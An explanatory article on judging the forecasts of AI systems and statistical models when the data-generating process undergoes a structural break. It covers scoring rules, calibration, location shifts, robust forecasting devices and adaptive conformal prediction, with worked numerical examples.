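# Evaluating AI forecasts when the world undergoes a structural break

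## What a forecasting record says, and what a break changes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now issue forecasts of prices, epidemics, weather and political events. Their developers support these forecasts with a record that compares past predictions with outcomes and summarizes the results in a few measures of accuracy. Every record comes from a particular period and is good evidence about the future only to the extent that the future works the same way. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relationships estimated from past data no longer hold. A pandemic, a currency reform or a new law can cause one. Evaluating forecasts under structural breaks means asking what a record from before the break can show about forecasts made after it.

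Economists faced this question long before anyone built a forecasting AI. In 1929 an economist named Smith identified unanticipated shifts in the level of a series as the main difficulty in forecasting that year's outcome, but *Modelling our Changing World* (Castle and Hendry, 2019) reports that this insight then "got forgotten". The question has come up again now that AI forecasters have strong records. In the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found was not statistically significant. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that in July the organisers of ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, had announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans. *The AI Forecasting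 Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says the task now is to learn how this success declines on less traditional kinds of question.

### Four kinds of system

A language-model forecaster is a large language model, often with search tools, used to estimate the probabilities of future events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes the usual design as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that runs it through a long research process. The companies FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build such systems.

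A time-series foundation model is a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of numerical series. It then forecasts a new series from that series' recent history, without further training (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). Current examples are small compared with language models. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters and Moirai 2.0 has 36 million (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026), and TimesFM 2.5 has 200 million (*Decouple to Reuse*, 2026).

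An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. It forecasts days ahead by repeatedly using its own output as input. Examples include GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs alongside its physics-based model.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment's state will change, often in response to actions. The Dreamer family of agents uses one to simulate actions before taking them, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can walk through.

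### How a record becomes a number

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A prediction interval gives a range for a quantity and the probability that the range will contain it, such as a 90% probability that inflation next year will be between 1.5% and 4%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 200 events, about 140 of them should happen. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. If 83 of 100 outcomes fall inside 90% intervals, coverage is 83% and the intervals are too narrow. A forecaster can do well on both measures without knowing much. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*,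 therefore recommend forecasts that are as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while remaining calibrated.

Scoring rules combine the two demands in one figure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not, so lower is better. (Most recent work follows this direction, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), though an influential 2007 paper used the opposite one.)

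The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief. A forecaster that believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it exaggerates to 90%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Under it, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it does better by overstating.

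For numerical outcomes the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In the notation of Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score summed over every possible threshold. Suppose a forecast puts half its probability on 2% inflation and half on 4%, and inflation turns out to be 4%. At every threshold between 2 and 4 the Brier score is 0.25, elsewhere it is zero, and the CRPS is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

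The choice between the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) matters a good deal when a trend breaks. Suppose an epidemic ends at 400 cases. One forecast gave even odds to 400 and 10,000 cases, and another gave even odds to 400 and 1,000,000. Both gave a 50% chance that cases would exceed 1,000, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 on that question. Their CRPS values, where lower is better, are 2,400 and 249,900. When Merrill, Lee and Karger scored the same language-model forecasts both ways, the more capable models did better on the Brier score and worse on CRPS.

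### Stationarity and the ways of losing it

All these measures are most likely to hold in the future when the data are stationary. Castle and Hendry call a series stationary when its mean and variance are finite and stay the same over time, and the relation between two observations may depend on how far apart they are but not on the date. Rolls of a die are stationary, so a record of a thousand rolls is a sound guide to the next thousand. Most social and economic series are not stationary. UK coal output, one of their examples, fell from about 250 million tonnes a year to almost nothing.

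A series can be nonstationary without a structural break. If each value equals the previous one plus a new random shock, the shocks accumulate and the series can drift any distance from its starting point, even though the rule that produces it never changes. A forecaster who knows the rule can widen the forecast intervals to account for this drift. A structural break changes the rule itself. Clements and Hendry, in *Forecasting with Breaks*, treat it as a permanent change in a model's parameters.

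The simplest kind of structural break is a location shift, in which a variable's mean jumps to a new value. Castle and Hendry illustrate it with a mean that goes from 0 to 2, and compare it with a shift in variance from 1 to 6. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 before the break, so that a 90% interval runs from about −1.64 to 1.64. If the variance rises to 6, forecasts remain right on average, but the interval's coverage drops to about 50%. If the mean moves to 2 instead, coverage drops to about 36%, and forecasts stay too low on average until someone revises the model.

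Forecast failure occurs when forecasts turn out significantly worse than the model's past fit suggested. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) attributes it mainly to location shifts, and seldom to model misspecification alone. A model is misspecified when it differs from the process that generated the data it was fitted to.

### Rare events, new inputs and new rules

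People often use "unprecedented" for three situations that call for different responses. A city's electricity demand can illustrate all three. Suppose demand on a summer day is 30 units plus 2 for every degree above 20°C, with some random variation. If the average summer day is 25°C, average demand is 40 units.

Suppose demand reaches 60 one day by chance, a rare event under unchanged rules. The best forecast for the next day is still the usual one. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish such a "black swan" from a location shift. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a draw ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, so the chance of two such independent draws in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. After a location shift, strange values come in a cluster because they are ordinary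 draws around a new mean. A forecaster can't tell from the first strange value alone which of the two has happened, so it will either react to flukes or, by waiting for more evidence, respond late to every real shift.

Suppose the climate warms until the average summer day is 8 degrees above 20°C. This changes the inputs but not the rule. A model that contains the correct rule and receives the right temperatures correctly forecasts average demand of 46. A model that ignores temperature keeps forecasting 40, which is too low by 6 on average. For the second model, the warming is a location shift in demand, so whether a change in the world breaks a forecast depends partly on what the forecaster takes into account.

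Finally, let the temperatures stay as they were while households buy air conditioners, so that each degree adds 3 units. Average demand rises to 45, and the old model forecasts 40 even with perfect knowledge of the temperature. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, separate these two sources of error algebraically. In a version of their model without the influence of the previous day's value, the expected error of a forecaster with the right rule for the past and known inputs is

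(a* − a) + (b* − b) × m*,

where a is the fixed part of the rule, b the effect of each unit of input, m the average input, and a star marks a value after the change. If only the average input moves, both brackets are zero. If the forecaster leaves the input out, a further term appears, b × (m* − m), which in the warming example is 2 × 3 = 6.

The algebra assumes that the model has the rule right everywhere. A trained network has it right, at best, only within the range of its training data, so a record heat wave may expose an error that didn't show up in mild summers. Machine-learning researchers use "out of distribution" both for inputs outside the range of the training data and for rules different from those that produced it. The difference matters because a better model of the old data could in principle have handled the heat wave, but no amount of old temperature and demand data would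 have shown how air conditioners would change demand.

### A perfect record with a failure inside it

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 90% probability to each of 1,000 events. Conditions stay stable for 960 of them, and 888 of those occur. A structural break affects the other 40, and only 12 of those occur. In total, 900 of the 1,000 events occur, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall.

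| Questions | Number | Came true | Share true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 960 | 888 | 92.5% | 0.07 |
| Touched by the break | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.57 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.09 |

The forecaster was slightly too cautious in calm conditions and badly overconfident in the break, and the two errors cancel out. On the break questions, a constant answer of 50% would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, less than half the forecaster's 0.57. Averaging a proper score over all the questions also obscures the problem. A rival who knew which questions the break would affect, and answered 30% on those and 92.5% on the rest, would score 0.075 overall against the forecaster's 0.090, which would look like a modest lead on most leaderboards.

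Whether 90% of a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 such forecasts came true, including 888 of the 960 on ordinary questions but only 12 of the 40 on questions affected by a break. If a break affects 400 of the next 1,000 questions and the forecaster does as well on each kind of question as before, 67.5% of its 90% forecasts will come true. The 40 break questions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. If one event affected them all, they are closer to a single observation of how the forecaster handles a break than to 40.

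More elaborate checks can also miss errors that cancel out. A common test for forecasts of a quantity records the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecast distributions are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts from a forecaster devised by the meteorologist Hamill, which picks at random among three faulty forecasts: one centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one centred correctly but too wide. The probabilities still spread almost perfectly evenly.

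They also define a stricter standard, complete calibration, which requires agreement within every subset of the forecasts. The forecaster with 1,000 questions fails this standard on the 40. An evaluator has to choose which subsets to check, and usually learns only afterwards which questions a break affected. Breaks can also mask one another. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) describes how several offsetting breaks can leave a model's average performance about where it was before.

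### Four questions for any evidence

An average can hide a lot, so it helps to ask whether a forecasting system can predict a break, how badly it fails when one comes, whether it signals its uncertainty, and how fast it recovers.

Foreseeing a break demands the most of a forecaster. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list the requirements. The break must be predictable, and relevant information must exist and be available at the forecast origin, the date of the forecast, after which the forecaster has no data. The model must incorporate that information, the forecaster needs a workable way of selecting the model, and the forecasts must be usefully accurate, with accurate measures of their uncertainty.

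Their main illustration is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Nobody had the information to predict the earthquake, but once the wave was moving, instruments like those already installed in the Pacific could have given warning of where it would strike. They had no clear-cut example of an economic break being forecast. A correct forecast may also leave no evidence that it was correct, because people who trust the warning may act to prevent the event.

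Tests on past breaks can make foresight look easier than it is, because information from after the forecast origin can leak to the forecaster. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of this leakage. The inputs may contain later data, or the model's training text may already have included the outcome.

Comparing errors before and after the break shows how severe a failure is. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the Brier score rises from 0.07 to 0.57. For quantities without an upper limit, such as cases or prices, the CRPS is more informative because it grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

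A system that cannot predict a break may still widen its intervals or move its probabilities towards 50% to signal that its forecasts have become less trustworthy. Computing coverage for the break separately from the calm periods shows whether these adjustments were large enough.

Time to recovery is the number of steps after a break until the forecast error returns to its earlier level. Suppose again that a mean jumps from 0 to 2. Ten steps later, a forecaster that uses the average of the last 100 observations will, on average, forecast only 0.2. One that repeats the latest observation is centred on the new mean after a single step. It is a crude example of a robust forecasting device, a rule that adapts quickly after a location shift but makes noisier forecasts in calm times. If the observations are independent, its error variance is about twice as large as the slower rule's in every calm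 period, so it would rank below that rule on a record from calm years.

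## Why forecasts fail: shifts in the mean and errors in the model

As Jennifer Castle and colleagues explain, the standard theory of economic forecasting assumes that the forecasting model represents the process well and that the structure of the economy stays roughly the same over the forecast period. If both assumptions hold, it makes sense to fit the best possible model to the best available data, and its forecasts should be about as accurate as its fit to the past. Forecast failure should not happen under this theory, but it happens often, so the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry replaced both assumptions in two books of the late 1990s. They instead assumed that models are simplified and wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and sometimes shift abruptly. Castle later joined them in extending the theory.

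Without the old assumptions, several familiar results can no longer be proved, according to Clements and Hendry (2008) in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*: that well-specified models forecast better than badly specified ones, that causal variables forecast better than irrelevant ones, and that intervals must widen as forecasts look further ahead. Forecasters still have a theory of which mistakes do serious damage.

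### How a wrong model can keep its promises

Take an outcome y that depends on one input z, observed a period earlier. In a stationary world one can write the process as

y = θ + β(z − κ) + e,

where κ is the mean of z, β is the effect of z, and e is noise with mean zero. Since z − κ averages zero, θ is the mean of y.

A forecaster who doesn't know that z matters fits a constant to the past values of y, and with enough data this constant converges to θ. The forecast error is then β(z − κ) + e. Both terms average zero, so the forecasts are unbiased, but their error variance is β²var(z) + var(e) instead of var(e). The past data contained the same extra variance, so the model's fit already reflects it and the prediction intervals allow for it. Castle and colleagues argue that the same holds for any number of inputs. In a stationary world, leaving out any subset of them makes forecasts less precise,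 but no worse than the past fit would lead one to expect.

Two flaws in a model can make its forecasts fail, or appear to fail, even without a structural break. A model that lacks a constant term when the mean is not zero will produce biased forecasts even if nothing changes. And if a model leaves a pattern in its errors, so that one positive error tends to follow another, the usual formulas can understate its error variance, and tests then report forecast failure too often. Clements and Hendry add a third flaw, a missing trend, which makes the forecasts drift further from the data each period.

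The protection also ends when the world stops being stationary. In the electricity example, the model without temperature did well until the climate warmed and the mean temperature rose. Including an irrelevant variable can be just as harmful, because a large shift in that variable later moves the forecasts but not the outcome.

Imprecise estimates can lie dormant in the same way. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, considers a regression with several inputs, estimated from T observations. He rewrites the inputs as uncorrelated combinations, where combination i has variance λᵢ in the past and λᵢ* in the future. The forecast-error variance is then approximately

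σ²(1 + (1/T) Σ λᵢ*/λᵢ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If nothing changes, every ratio equals 1, and ten inputs with 100 observations add only 10% to the variance. Now suppose two of the inputs have always moved almost exactly together, so that their difference had a variance of 0.001. The data say next to nothing about what this difference does, which is harmless as long as it stays tiny. If its variance rises to 0.1, the ratio is 100, and this one combination doubles the error variance. The true relation between inputs and outcome has not changed at all.

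### When the mean moves

Suppose now that the forecaster has found the exact process, with the right input and the right coefficients, and that θ jumps to θ* at the forecast origin. Outcomes follow θ* + β(z − κ) + e, while the forecasts are still θ + β(z − κ). Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ* − θ + e.

The average error equals the full size of the shift, and it stays there in every later period until someone revises θ. Perfect knowledge of the past gives no protection. (Castle and colleagues point out that misspecification is still necessary for failure in one sense: a model that matched the process at every date, including those after the break, would never fail.)

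If the slope changes to β* while θ and κ stay where they were, the error is

(β* − β)(z − κ) + e.

This error averages zero because z − κ does, so the forecasts remain right on average but become less precise, with an error variance of (β* − β)²var(z) + var(e). Castle and colleagues state the same result for a change in κ, the mean of the input, but this understates the error of a model that includes z. If the mean of z rises by 4 while the mean of y stays the same, a model with a slope of 0.5 that still measures z from its old mean will forecast 2 units too high on average.

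A change in slope can also shift the mean of the outcome (a location shift), as when air conditioners raised average demand in the electricity example. Forecasts remain unbiased after a slope change only if the mean of the outcome stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose y = 2 + 0.5z + e, where z and e are independent and normal, z has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and e has standard deviation 1. Two models forecast y, and neither changes after the break. The first uses the correct equation. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1, so its 90% interval is its forecast plus or minus 1.64. The second omits z and always forecasts 2. Its error variance is 0.5² × 4 + 1 = 2, so its 90% interval is 2 plus or minus 2.33.

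| Situation | Model | Average error | Mean squared error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | Correct | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| No break | Omits z | 0 | 2 | 90% |
| Mean jumps from 2 to 5 | Correct before the break | 3 | 10 | 9% |
| Mean jumps from 2 to 5 | Omits z | 3 | 11 | 32% |
| Slope rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | Correct before the break | 0 | 5 | 54% |
| Slope rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | Omits z | 0 | 10 | 54% |

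When the mean jumps, the first model's errors become 3 + e. An outcome then lands inside the interval only if e is between about −4.64 and −1.36, which has a probability of 9%. The model that omits z covers 32% of outcomes because its intervals were already wider. Its squared error is still larger, so its higher coverage does not mean that it predicted the break better.

When the slope rises, the first model's errors become z + e, with a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Its 90% interval then reaches only 0.74 standard deviations to either side, so coverage falls to 54% even though the forecasts are right on average.

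The theory that shifts in the mean cause forecast failure is therefore about bias, meaning long runs of errors in the same direction. Calibration depends on the whole distribution of the errors, so any break that changes their spread can ruin it. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, notes that a change which preserves the mean may still require different forecast intervals, and his later paper adds that stated error variances are incorrect after a break. He expects shifts in the mean to matter more.

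Whether they do depends on the sizes involved. Clements and Hendry simulated a system of two variables, each of which depends on the previous values of both. When they changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by between 30 and 100 standard deviations of the noise but kept the long-run means fixed, the resulting series looked almost the same as those with no break. When they moved only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, the break was obvious. The rise in slope has a larger effect in the worked example because z varies so much. If z had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, the same rise would lower the correct model's coverage only to 86%.

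With the larger spread, the slope change also counts as forecast failure in the ordinary sense, because the forecasts are much less accurate than the past fit. A test at the 5% level that compares the sum of ten squared errors with the old noise variance would detect the change about 96% of the time, but a forecaster who watched only the average error could miss it.

### Seven sources of forecast error

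*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) divides a forecast error into seven parts. The middle column of the table applies this scheme to the worked example.

| Source of error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Location shift in the forecast period | The mean moves from 2 to 5 | Bias |
| Change in a slope | The effect of z moves from 0.5 to 1.5 | More variance; no bias if the mean of y stays the same |
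| Wrong mean or trend in the model of the past | The model ignores an earlier jump in the mean | Bias, which tests on past data should reveal |
| Wrong inputs or lags | The model omits z | More variance, already visible in the past fit; often no bias |
| Mismeasured data at the forecast origin | The latest z is wrong and someone revises it later | Can resemble a temporary location shift |
| Estimation error | The model puts the slope at 0.6 | Mainly more variance |
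| Noise | e | Variance that no model can remove |

Hendry's 2008 paper gives the algebra for series with memory. In the simplest version, a series closes part of the gap to its mean μ each period, and a share ρ of the gap remains. Suppose that at the forecast origin the mean changes to μ* and the share to ρ*. For a forecast h periods ahead, the two changes contribute

(1 − ρ*ʰ)(μ* − μ) and (ρ*ʰ − ρʰ)(y − μ),

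where y is the latest value of the series. The first term, from the change in the mean, grows with the horizon until it equals the full shift. The second, from the change in memory, is zero on average, since the series is above its mean about as often as below.

The second term may not be zero on a particular date, though. If the share rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the series is 10 units above its mean, the next forecast will be 3 units too low. A change in dynamics during a boom can therefore make several forecasts err in the same direction. Hendry accepts that such effects grow with the distance from the mean, but they fade as the forecast horizon lengthens, while the effect of a location shift does not.

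His full list for this kind of model has eight terms, and only two of them cause bias. One is the change in the mean. The other is a wrong mean in the model of the past. This second term is usually zero because almost all estimation methods make past errors average zero.

### Models that return to the old mean

Most economic forecasting models contain a long-run average and pull their forecasts towards it. Economists used to call one large family of them "error-correction models". Clements and Hendry prefer "equilibrium-correction", because these models do not correct their errors when the equilibrium moves.

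Suppose households save 10% of their income on average, and any gap between the saving rate and this average halves each period. The model forecasts that the next value will be halfway between the latest value and 10%. Then the average falls to 6%. Without noise, the saving rate goes from 10% to 8%, 7%, 6.5% and 6.25%.

| Period after the shift | Actual rate | Old model | Old model in differences | Repeat the last change |
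|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 8.25 | 6.25 | 6 |

From the second period on, the old model always forecasts a rise, but the actual rate keeps falling. Each forecast is 2 points too high, which is half of the 4-point shift in the mean. New data do not reduce the error, because the model still forecasts a return toward 10 after every low value.

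The same weakness affects regressions, vector autoregressions (in which several series depend on one another's past values) and large theoretical models of whole economies. It also affects GARCH models, which forecast the volatility of financial prices and assume that it returns to a long-run level. If that level shifts, their forecast intervals will be too narrow or too wide until the model is updated.

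British money demand is a real example. In 1984 a change in the law led banks to pay interest on current accounts, and people began to hold more money in them. Clements and Hendry show forecasts from a model that left out this new interest rate, though its equation for money had been stable for almost a decade. The model predicted falls in the real money stock during the fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes lay outside its 95% intervals. It had passed its tests on past data, but Clements and Hendry remark that no such test could have revealed a failure caused by a later shift.

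### Robust forecasting devices

The simplest repair is intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds the model's latest error to the next forecast. In the saving example, the old model's forecast was 2 points too high in period 1, so the forecaster subtracts 2 from its next forecast of 9 and gets 7, the correct value.

Noise makes this repair costly. Let δ be the size of a lasting shift and σ² the variance of the noise, independent from one period to the next. Without correction, the mean squared error after the shift is δ² + σ². With correction, the shift appears in both the new error and the old one and cancels out, which leaves the difference between two draws of noise. That difference has a variance of 2σ². Correction therefore lowers the squared error if

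δ² + σ² > 2σ²,

or in other words if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. In the worked example, where the mean jumps by 3 and σ is 1, correction reduces the mean squared error of the correct model from 10 to 2.

The correction works only from the second period after the jump, once there is an error to learn from. In calm times it raises the squared error from 1 to 2. With a shift of this size, it lowers the average squared error if the forecaster would otherwise spend more than one period in nine with an outdated mean. The intervals also need to be wider, because corrected forecasts with the original width of plus or minus 1.64 would cover only about three quarters of outcomes, even in calm times.

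Another method, differencing, gives the same result. The forecaster uses the change in the model's equation from one period to the next, rather than the equation itself. This removes the constants and, with them, the old mean. In the saving example, the differenced model predicts that each change will be half the previous one, so it is wrong once and then exact. Castle and colleagues show algebraically that differencing is the same as adding the model's latest error to its forecast.

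A cruder method, which needs no model, forecasts that the last observed change will repeat. In the table its error shrinks from 2 points to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Clements and Hendry explain in their 2010 chapter why such a naive rule often beats careful models. The latest change comes from the real process, so it already reflects every break and every influence that the forecaster left out, and the forecaster has nothing to estimate. But it also contains the latest noise and is one period old. They concede that the method "does not really 'forecast'" but follows outcomes closely after the event.

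In his 2005 paper, Hendry compares two ways of forecasting British money demand, a rule of this kind and a model that includes the new interest rate on current accounts. The rule had almost no bias, with an average error of −0.01% against 0.9% for the model, but its errors varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.25% against 1.19%. Taking bias and variability together, the model with the right causal information was more accurate, although it had the advantage of current values for some of its inputs. A robust forecasting device is mainly useful when the forecaster doesn't know which variable is missing.

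Exponential smoothing partly corrects for each error by setting the next forecast equal to the previous one plus a fixed share of the latest error. For a series that varies independently around a constant mean, a share of one half gives an error variance of 1.33σ². Four periods after a location shift, the forecasts still miss by an average of 6% of the shift. A share of one tenth reduces the error variance to 1.05σ² while the mean is stable, but the forecasts still miss by an average of 66% of the shift after four periods. Time-series foundation models that rescale each series by its recent mean have some of this adaptability built in.

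These devices can also make forecasts worse. Suppose the latest figure is 3 units too high because of a recording error. Intercept correction carries the mistake forward and makes the next forecast 3 units too high. The forecaster should carry the latest error forward in full after a real shift but discount it after a measurement error, and nobody can tell the two apart from a single observation. Hendry suspects this conflict explains many of the cases in which intercept correction and differencing have done badly.

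By contrast, when the slope in the worked example rises to 1.5, the correct model's errors have no bias. If z is independent from period to period, adding the latest error to the next forecast doubles the mean squared error from 5 to 10. The right response is to widen the intervals at once and re-estimate the slope when there are enough data. A forecaster therefore needs to know what kind of break has occurred, or at least whether recent errors share a sign.

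How often forecasters can start afresh also affects which method does best. Clements and Hendry describe a comparison by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen, who tested simple differencing rules against a model like that of Norway's central bank. Over a single horizon of 12 quarters, the model did best and the rule with the most differencing did worst. When they split the same period into three and made new forecasts for each part, that rule did best, because more starting points gave more chances to forecast from a date just after a shift. In UK data, Castle and colleagues found that robust devices avoided the systematic errors standard models made in forecasting output growth in the 2008 recession, but did not improve forecasts of unemployment, which had no evident location shift.

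### What it would take to forecast the break itself

Robust devices only shorten the period of failure. In their 2011 chapter, Castle and colleagues apply their six conditions for forecasting a break to the financial crisis that began in 2007, and few of them clearly held. The crisis was only partly predictable. Some of its causes were already in place, including sub-prime loans and high leverage, but others were decisions that could have gone the other way, such as letting Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Some relevant information existed, and part of it may have been available at the forecast origin, but the scale of banks' off-balance-sheet loans came to light only later. They write that building such information into a forecasting model is "always problematic in economics". Economists also disagree about how to select the model, though Castle and colleagues consider this one of the least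 doubtful steps. On useful accuracy, they expect forecasts of the timing, sign and size of economic breaks to have very wide margins of error, with no reliable way to measure those margins.

They also separate two kinds of information. Regular forces, such as prices, incomes and interest rates, explain the ordinary movements of a series. Break drivers explain sudden shifts, and may come from law, politics, technology or war. For British money demand, the break driver was an act of Parliament. A language-model forecaster can read about a bill before it becomes law, which a model given only past numbers cannot do. This helps the forecaster have the relevant information by the forecast origin, but it doesn't ensure that the other conditions are met.

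A variable that explains past breaks helps forecast a new break only if the variable itself jumps first, and early enough to be of use. Otherwise the forecaster has to predict that variable's jump instead. Hendry gives the example of inflation in the mid-1970s. A model that included oil prices could explain the inflation afterwards, but could have forecast it only by forecasting the oil crisis.

If nobody can foresee the break, a forecaster may still try to model the transition while it is under way. This requires assumptions about the shape of the change when few data are available to check them. Castle and colleagues found that modelling the transition after a location shift was not much better than using a robust device.

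### Broken parameters and unbroken forecasts

Rossi (2019) argues in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that looking for breaks in a model's parameters is the wrong test for an evaluator, because such breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance.

The model that omits z has an error variance of β²var(z) + var(e), which was 2 before any break. Suppose the slope β triples from 0.5 to 1.5 while the standard deviation of z falls from 2 to two thirds. Their product is still 1, so the error variance is still 2. The accuracy and coverage of the forecasts are therefore unchanged, even though the slope has tripled.

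If the slope instead stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation of z rises from 2 to 6, the error variance again rises to 10 and coverage again falls to 54%, just as they did when the slope tripled and z varied as before. A test for a break in the slope would correctly find none. The correct model still forecasts as well as before, so the gap between the two models widens even though every coefficient is constant.

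Rossi's point is compatible with the doctrine about location shifts, because a lasting jump in the mean biases forecasts from an unchanged model, while her examples depend on variances. But her point changes what an evaluator should measure. She recommends testing forecast performance directly, over short stretches of time instead of over the whole record.

Rossi's evidence comes from forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. The usual test checks whether forecast errors average zero and are unrelated to the forecasts themselves. Over the whole period, it showed no sign of a problem in either set, with p-values of about 0.8, because the early and late errors offset each other. Rossi then repeated the test in a moving window and compared the largest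 result with a critical value designed for such a search, and both sets of forecasts failed.

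## Statistical guarantees and alarms

Rossi's tests apply to a completed record. Someone who relies on a forecasting system would also like a guarantee that holds through a break or, failing that, an alarm soon after one. Statisticians have developed methods for both, and their value depends on how well they work in the first days or months after a break.

### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a forecasting model's past errors into prediction intervals. It treats the model as a black box, so it works for both simple regressions and large neural networks. The usual version keeps some past outcomes out of the model's training data, called the calibration set, and measures how far the model's forecast was from each one. With 99 such errors, the 90% interval for the next outcome is the new forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest error.

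A counting argument justifies this. It assumes that the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 with 90% probability. The argument holds for any model, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

A structural break violates exchangeability because the large errors come last. In the worked example where the mean jumps from 2 to 5, a large calibration set from before the break gives an interval of plus or minus 1.64, and coverage drops from 90% to 9%. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, points out that even in a stable world, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, and coverage with a single set can be noticeably lower.

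*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes two earlier repairs, both of which need advance knowledge of the break. One gives more weight to calibration errors whose inputs resemble the new inputs. It works if the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same and the forecaster knows how the inputs have changed. In the electricity example, it could handle a warmer climate but not the spread of air conditioners. The other widens the intervals enough to cover every new distribution within a fixed distance of the old one, so someone has to set a limit on the size of the break beforehand.

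### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès's own method, adaptive conformal inference, needs no such knowledge. It keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which can differ from the target miss rate α, and repeats three steps:

1. Issue the conformal interval for a miss rate of αₜ. A lower αₜ gives a wider interval.
2. Observe the outcome, and set errₜ to 1 if it falls outside the interval and to 0 if it falls inside.
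3. Update the working rate: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ controls how fast the method adapts. With a target miss rate of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes undo one miss.

When αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide. An infinite interval can't miss, so αₜ must then rise again. At the other end, an αₜ above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses. The working rate is thus trapped between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total movement after T steps equals γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, that difference is limited too. Dividing by T gives the guarantee

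|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

which holds for any data whatsoever, including data with structural breaks. If the working rate starts at the target of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 500 steps it is about 0.36, so the guarantee allows any miss rate from 0 to 46%. After 10,000 steps, which is about 40 years of trading days, it is 0.018, and the miss rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%.

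Most of the slack in the bound allows for intervals that miss too rarely, which is harmless. Fang gives a tighter bound on the excess miss rate, (α + γ)/(γT), which is 21/T with these numbers. Over 500 steps, this allows at most 71 misses instead of the intended 50, an excess rate of 0.042, but the 21 extra misses may all come in a row.

Suppose they do, and that αₜ is 0.1 when a break comes. After 22 straight misses αₜ is 0.001, and the 23rd takes it below zero, which makes the next interval infinite. If wide intervals in calm times had raised αₜ to 0.2 before the break, it would take 45 straight misses to produce an infinite interval.

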